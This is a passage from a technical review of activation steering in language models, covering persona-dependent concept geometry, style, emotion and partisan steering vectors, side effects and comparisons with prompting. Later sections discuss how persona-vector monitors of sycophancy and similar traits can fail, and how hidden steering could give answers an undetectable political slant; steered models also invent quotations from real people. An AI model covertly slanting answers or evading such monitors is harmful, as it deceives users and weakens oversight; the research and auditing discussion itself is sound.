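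Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play. The direction seems to measure something like what the current speaker would assert, which matches the truth as long as the speaker is a reliable assistant. One would expect this if next-token training teaches a model to infer how a text came about, since a speaker's next words depend on what that speaker claims, whether or not it is true. However, they tested only a few conversations and did not check whether the model used the direction. In separate experiments, adding the same vector at different points in a conversation sometimes had opposite effects.

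In those experiments, the probe stayed fixed while the answers moved along it. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (*Persona Perspectives*, 2026) examined whether the directions also move relative to each other. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as either an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. For each persona, they also built a separate set of 33 directions from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard.

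Without a persona, how close the model placed a word to "liberal" was almost uncorrelated with how close it placed the word to "good" (0.02). With a liberal persona, the correlation was 0.75. With a conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" instead, with a correlation of 0.79. The direction from "hard" to "soft" also changed, with "hard" closer to "good" and "strong" for the conservative persona than for the liberal one.

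These shifts were very similar in eight models from four families. They also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between two sets of word2vec vectors, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. This is some of the best evidence that co-occurrence shapes the directions in a modern language model. But the co-occurrence view leaves out how a language model can move between the two arrangements after one sentence of instruction, whereas word2vec needed a separate set of vectors for each side.

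The rearrangement also affected behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one direction and asked it to rate words on another, the side effects matched the angles between directions under the current persona more closely than those under the opposite persona. Steering towards "soft" can therefore have different side effects depending on the persona the model has adopted.

They then trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without a persona, and applied them to disputed ones. For moral positions that conservatives tend to hold, the median probability the probes gave of the position being acceptable was 3% to 21% when the model spoke as a liberal and 67% to 97% when it spoke as a conservative, depending on the type of probe. On uncontroversial statements, the same probes remained at least 88% accurate under both personas. Much of the rest of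 the space also stayed in place, with "lawyer" close to "attorney" under both personas.

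## What happens when a model is steered towards a style or a stance

To make a model write more formally, a researcher first needs a vector that points from casual to formal. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect a set of formal texts and a set of casual ones.
2. Run the model over both sets and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations over each set, then subtract the casual average from the formal one.
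4. While the model writes, add a multiple of this difference to its activations at that layer, at every token.

Researchers compute and apply steering vectors in different ways. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average of several other styles instead of a single opposite style, and added the result at every layer.

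The model being steered can also write the texts itself, as in persona vectors, a method Anthropic published in 2025. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) applied this method to writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They had a strong language model write instructions to show a trait, instructions to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model they wanted to steer answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. A third model scored the answers, and the researchers discarded those that had not followed the instruction before taking the averages.

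### What else the vector contains

Subtracting the averages removes what the two sets of texts share and keeps every difference between them, including any the researcher didn't intend. Suppose the first entry of the activations tracks formality and the second tracks length. The casual texts are short messages with an average of (1, 2), and the formal texts are long letters with an average of (4, 6). The vector is then (3, 4), and adding it lengthens the model's answers more than it makes them formal. If the researcher adds long casual messages and short formal notes until both sets average 4 for length, the vector becomes (3, 0).

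It is hard to balance the sets like this for every property. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, asked a language model for rewrites that changed one aspect of a text and left the others alone. GPT-4.1 then scored how much each of six aspects had changed:

| Intended change | Rewrites in which this aspect changed most |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% |
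| Tone | 93.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% |
| Organisation of the text | 25.5% |

A writer can swap one word without changing the rest of a text, but reorganising an argument usually changes its tone and wording too. A steering vector for organisation made from such rewrites would therefore also capture much of the change in tone and wording.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

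If a researcher adds the vector too early, the model may not yet represent the property in a form that the vector matches, and if they add it too late, few layers remain to carry the change into the output. Hu and colleagues tried a vector for left-wing economic views at different layers of Llama 3 8B and found that the middle layers worked best. At very early or very late layers, the vector either pushed the activations far outside their normal range or hardly changed them.

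The strength matters just as much, partly because, at the output, a vector shifts the log-odds of a word in proportion to its strength, so the odds grow exponentially. Suppose strength 1 multiplies the odds of "regarding" by 4, and the word has a probability of one in a thousand at a point where it would be ungrammatical. Strength 1 raises the probability to only 0.4%, but strength 5 multiplies the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes the model more likely than not to write "regarding". A strong vector in a middle layer can also produce activations unlike any in training, so training has never shaped how the later layers respond to them.

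Researchers therefore have to search for a workable steering strength. For each trait, Subbiah and colleagues tried several strengths at two layers. They kept the setting that brought out the trait most among those that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Tran and colleagues adjusted the strength for each text. They raised it until the model began to repeat itself or failed to finish, then lowered it.

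### What the three explanations predict

If a model learns concepts from which words occur together, steering it towards one property should also bring out whatever usually accompanies that property in the training text. Steering towards the accompanying property should likewise bring out the first, because co-occurrence is mutual. Steering should work well for properties marked by many common words, and badly for rare properties and those that depend on how words combine, such as irony.

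On the inference view, a steering vector changes the model's estimate of how the text came about. Everything that depends on this estimate should change together, including the kind of document the model writes and the sources it cites. The vector should have less effect when the prompt is strong evidence for a different style.

The view that the text contained labels predicts less about vectors. It mainly concerns the names of styles, so it predicts that asking for a style by name should work well, at least for styles people often name.

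### Steering along party lines

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Wendy Tam looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers, for a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam used 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

Tam then trained a probe at each layer on the activations at the last token of each tweet. Tam measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached 0.945 at layer 18, or 0.935 on tweets that the probe had not trained on. The probes read only the last token, and little information from the rest of the tweet can have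 moved there by the early layers, so the low AUCs in those layers don't show that partisan vocabulary is uninformative.

At layer 18, the difference between the Republican and Democratic averages had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's AUC as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But the probe is also a single direction, so the gap by itself shows only that the difference of averages, which ignores how much each entry varies within a party, was a poor direction for reading partisanship.

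For steering, Tam used the probe's direction at layer 18, where the signal was stable and there were still layers left to respond. The prompts were 150 openings on contested issues, and the changes amounted to 15% to 30% of the length of the activations. These are five of the results:

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | give every American health insurance | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
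| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise the earnings of about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
| Bernie Sanders represents | the progressive wing of his party | "the radical left" |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless", according to Harry Reid | raise costs for people with existing illnesses |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump" |

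The model reversed its stance on the first two prompts. On Obamacare, it opposed repeal both times and changed only how it argued, quoting a Democratic senator when steered left and citing medical charities when steered right. The answers about the Supreme Court don't fit the intended directions, since adding seats to the court was mainly a Democratic proposal. Steering clearly changed the text, but these examples don't suggest that it reliably produced the intended position.

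Many answers contained invented quotations from real people. When steered right on Medicare for All, the model invented a prediction by the Republican congressman Mo Brooks of a 20% to 30% tax increase. In other answers, when steered left, it invented statements by Anthony Fauci and the Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow. Tam could not find a source for the statements, although the speakers' general politics were correct. This fits the inference view, because a partisan passage about health policy is often a news story or press release, and these usually quote someone. Co-occurrence could also explain the choice of names, since politicians' names often appear near their positions. The model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam deleted the partisan direction, so some of the invention may be this small model's normal behaviour.

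Deleting the direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the model described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and wrote that repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis". Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread throughout its parameters, that partisanship may have more than one dimension, or that later layers may restore the signal. A simpler possible explanation is that deleting a direction sets every text's score along it to zero, which need not be the neutral point. In the earlier example with 3a + 2b, where the dividing line was at 13, deleting the direction would give every text a score of 0, more casual than any of the texts there.

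Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 18 into 32,768 features. Five of the ten features with the most weight in telling the parties apart responded to recognisable talking points. One responded to complaints about tax collection, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to voting rights. The partisan direction therefore seems to be partly a combination of topics that appear together in politicians' tweets, as the co-occurrence view predicts.

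### Emotions as readers perceive them

Most tests of steering use a language model as the judge, but Diallo and colleagues used human raters. They made vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments, then added these vectors to a version of Llama 3 8B as it responded to 19 prompts. Each of 190 native English speakers rated 48 texts for all six emotions from 0 to 7.

| Emotion | Labelled comments | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength |
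|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 |

Steering worked best for the two rarest emotions in the comments, which is evidence against the idea that rare properties steer badly. But those comments were used to make the vectors, and the model's training text may have had a different mix of emotions. Steering failed only for surprise. Surprise depends on what the writer expected, so it may depend too much on context for a fixed vector to capture. It may also be hard to recognize in writing, since the raters agreed about it much less than about the other emotions.

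Steering towards anger also raised the ratings for disgust and sadness, and steering towards fear also raised the ratings for sadness. The co-occurrence view predicts this kind of side effect, because these emotions often appear together in ordinary writing. An automatic emotion classifier mostly did not detect this, and its scores for emotions other than the target were stable or lower.

For most emotions, the texts were about equally easy to understand up to a steering strength of 0.15 or 0.2, then became less clear. The highest ratings for disgust and fear therefore came from texts that were harder to read.

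### Thirty-six writing preferences

Subbiah and colleagues tested steering towards 36 stylistic preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most steerable in both models. Rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and the third person were among the ten least steerable in both. Some preferences worked in only one model, as emojis did in Qwen.

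The researchers suggest that steering succeeds with traits that are common in the models' usual output and affect the whole text, and fails with traits that are unconventional or local. Rarity alone can't explain the failures, because they include the third person and conditional sentences, which are extremely common in English. The difference between global and local traits is a more convincing explanation, because a steering vector gives the same push at every token. This suits a formal tone, which affects every sentence, but in a rhyming poem the right word depends on how an earlier line ended.

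The vectors' effects also varied by task. The researchers had made the vectors from answers to short general questions, and when they used them on summaries and emails, many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. This fits the inference view, because a request to summarise a scientific abstract is strong evidence for an impersonal style. But the tweet style became stronger in both models. The researchers also used a different judge and rating scale for the summaries and emails, so some of the changes may come from the scoring.

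Combining vectors worked badly. In Qwen, the best compromise was to scale two vectors to the same length and add their average at layer 20. The two traits then scored an average of 56 out of 100, 20 points lower than when steering towards each trait alone, and coherence was 76. Adding each vector at its own best layer gave a trait score of 50 and a coherence of only 41. With four traits, most methods made the model express them weakly or not at all.

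Geometry explains some of this. A researcher may have already tuned each of two vectors to the highest strength that keeps the text coherent. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles, adding both in full moves the activations about 1.4 times as far as adding either one alone. Averaging them keeps the text coherent but halves the push towards each trait.

### The style of one author

An author's style combines many habits, so it is harder to steer a model towards than formality. To imitate an author, Tran and colleagues had a language model paraphrase a sample of that person's writing with one aspect of its style reversed, such as replacing figurative language with literal language. They then subtracted the paraphrase's activations from those of the original. They did this for seven aspects of style.

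The vectors for the aspects were fairly similar. After the researchers removed the largest shared component, the remainders had on average 63% of the length of the full vectors, and 60% of the pairs of remainders pointed in partly opposite directions. Averaging the vectors therefore cancels some of what distinguishes them. In development tests with the four most useful aspects, a plain average scored 0.442 for style match, while the vector for figurative language alone scored 0.463. A method that gave more weight to large and consistent entries scored 0.485.

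The remainders carried information about style, since adding them to the shared component improved the match and reversing them made it worse. Du and colleagues found a similar structure in sentiment, with one shared direction and a remainder that varied with tone and audience.

It is less clear what the shared component represents. Every vector came from subtracting a model's paraphrases from a person's writing, so the component might be whatever separates human text from this model's paraphrases. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases.

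### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made vectors for 67 behaviours of chat assistants, including thoroughness, conciseness and disclosing uncertainty. In each of three models, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. The researchers added each of these vectors at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, and a separate model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

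Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. About 64% of the variation in the effects followed a single pattern, which ran from terse answers to answers that took more initiative and explained more. Length itself accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

In text written without steering, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the behaviours moved together much less than they did under steering. Averaging the steering effects over many prompts removes noise, which could explain part of this difference. The way the researchers made the vectors could also contribute. Prompts that call for initiative, explanation or extra guidance all tend to produce fuller answers, so the vectors made from them may each contain some elaboration.

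In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among the pairs of styles with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Co-occurrence alone can't explain this, because if thorough answers disclose uncertainty more often than average, answers that disclose uncertainty must also be thorough more often than average. The same rule of probability applies to inferences about the writer, so they can't explain it alone either.

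This could happen because each vector also captures other traits of the examples used to make it. In a simple case, the first entry of the activations measures thoroughness and the second measures disclosure of uncertainty. If the thorough examples also happened to be more cautious, their vector might be (3, 1). If the examples that disclosed uncertainty happened to be brief, theirs might be (−1, 3). Adding the first vector raises disclosure by 1, while adding the second lowers thoroughness by 1. Yet the two vectors are at right angles, so a researcher who compared them would expect no side effects. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects they measured.

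Requesting a style in the prompt also has side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to answer in one of 12 styles and used one of the three, Qwen3 8B, to compare the results with plain answers. It rated the requested concise answers as more expert than the plain ones in only 25.6% of comparisons.

Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in Llama 3. These are the shares of comparisons in which its answers beat the plain ones:

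| Method | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for concise answers | 81% | 28% |
| Ask for concise and expert answers | 48% | 71% |
| Ask for concise answers and add an expertise vector | 37% | 66% |

Both repairs made the answers less concise. A short answer has less room to display expertise, so this may have little to do with how the model represents the two styles. Other combinations worked better. Adding an empathy vector to answers that were meant to be curious made them more empathetic and more curious.

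### Why a vector fails on some inputs

A vector that works on average can still have the wrong effect on many individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each set, Braun made a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. On about a third of the questions, the vector made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

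The best sign of a reliable vector was agreement among the differences averaged to make it. If one pair of answers differs by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1), the average difference is (3, 0), which is close to both. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0). Each difference is then over three times as long as the vector and points mostly in another direction. Braun found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable sets and over four times as long in the least steerable ones.

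Braun tried seven ways of prompting the model for the original answers, including explicit instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they were about equally reliable and mostly worked on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no fixed vector can represent them well. The questions didn't test style, but the same measure could help predict how well steering will work for a given style.

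### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest alternative to steering is to ask for the style in the prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the two on personality, sentiment and features of language. Prompting did better overall, and adding examples to the prompt improved it further. Steering matched or beat prompting only for the broadest descriptions of a trait, and it fell further behind as the descriptions became more specific.

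*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also reports that steering towards particular people or professions, such as Marie Curie or a doctor, scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting. The view that the text contained labels could explain this. Marie Curie's name is attached to a great deal of text about her, and a prompt can draw on all of it, while a fixed vector has to compress the role into one shift. Steering worked well for simple formatting such as double spacing, but for writing in capital letters it often scored below the prompting baseline.

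However, steering raised hallucination (inventing facts) by over 60 points more than prompting did. Steering also had a strong effect on power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One likely reason is that developers train chat models to avoid these behaviors, which makes prompting for them less effective.

A newer steering method narrows the gap with prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method scores 75% to 151% higher than the plain difference of averages on AxBench, a test of steering towards particular topics. Prompting still did better there, but the new method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Steering's disadvantage is therefore partly due to the crude way researchers usually make the vectors.

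Imitating an author is another case where steering has an advantage, since much of a person's style is hard to put into words. When Tran and colleagues simply asked a model to imitate a Reddit user, it copied much of the sample and produced text 14 to 23 times as long as the original. Prompting methods that first described the user's style avoided most of the copying. With Qwen3 4B, they scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on one measure of style, while steering scored 0.68. On another measure, steering scored only slightly higher than prompting, at 0.67 compared with 0.65.

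There is less evidence about fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired style. It requires more data and computation than making a steering vector, but it can change how the model responds to each context instead of adding the same shift everywhere. Hu and colleagues cite a project that fine-tuned the same models into left-leaning and right-leaning versions but did not test steering alongside them.

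Tran and colleagues compared steering with TinyStyler, a small model trained to imitate authors. Excluding ties, people preferred the steered text in 114 of 185 comparisons on Reddit posts, even though TinyStyler had trained on posts from the same collection. But Tran and colleagues steered a different model, and TinyStyler's outputs were over four times as long as the originals, which may have put readers off. For formality alone, steering had little advantage over TinyStyler. A fair test would fine-tune and steer the same model on the same examples.

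### Monitoring and adjusting a model's character

Anthropic developed persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Developers can use these vectors to monitor a model as well as to steer it. If the activations move far along the sycophancy vector during a conversation, the model may be becoming sycophantic. Developers can also run the model over new training data to look for texts that might encourage the trait.

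The results on style suggest caution about both uses. Subbiah and colleagues warn that a vector made from one kind of text may be an unreliable monitor for another, because its effect on the output varied so much between general questions, summaries and emails. The persona-vector method also uses the difference of averages, which was poor at telling Republican tweets from Democratic ones in Tam's experiment. It put 28.5% of pairs in the wrong order (an AUC of 0.715), compared with 5.5% for the probe. A developer would do better to monitor with a probe trained on varied texts and use the difference of averages only for steering.

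Adjusting a model's character can also have side effects. Suppose a developer adds a vector to make an assistant warmer and wants to be sure it will still refuse dangerous requests. A common check is to measure how similar the new vector is to the one for refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the actual effect on refusal, so a low similarity doesn't show that the assistant will still refuse.

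A method that follows the vector through the model worked better. It estimates from text written without steering how a change at one layer usually affects a later layer, then uses probes to read the predicted result. It correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the major side effects. Developers could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but they would still have to run the tests because roughly a quarter of the forecasts were wrong.

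### Undisclosed slant

Anyone who controls a model's activations could use the same technique to give its answers a political slant. A user who sees only the answers cannot directly detect this, because the vector is not part of the prompt. The vector is the same for every text, so a developer could build it into the model permanently.

The slant can extend to questions with no explicit political content. Tam steered the model as it answered five of these. When asked for the best places to move to in the US, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Asked about the American Dream, it described a book on racial injustice when steered left and a conservative radio programme when steered right. Tam found no effect on questions about cars and home energy. The inference view predicts this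 kind of spread, since a writer's politics affect which authors they cite and perhaps which cities they like.

Tam argues that a model may also slant its answers without anyone adding a vector, by inferring the user's politics and reflecting them back. The steering experiments show that the model's answers change when its activations move far enough along the partisan direction, but not whether a user's own words move them that far. Testing this would require varying the hints about the user and measuring both the activations and the answers.

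A subtle slant would be harder to notice than a strong one. When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B towards the political right on inherited wealth, moderate steering produced an answer that supported inheritance but still mentioned concerns. Stronger steering made the answer less coherent, which might alert readers that the model had been steered.

A neutral answer doesn't prove that the model's activations are neutral either. In another test, Hu and colleagues steered the model towards the political right and asked whether higher taxes on the rich would be good for society. "Negative" was among the most likely next words in the later layers, but "subject" replaced it in the last two, apparently as the start of a reply that the question was subjective.

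Asking a steered model whether its answers are biased is unlikely to help, because the steering vector can also affect that judgement, as it did in Zhang's experiments. Auditors with access to the activations could look for a constant shift along a political direction. Without that access, they would need to compare many answers with those of a version of the model they trust, since a single recommendation of Portland or Tulsa looks reasonable.
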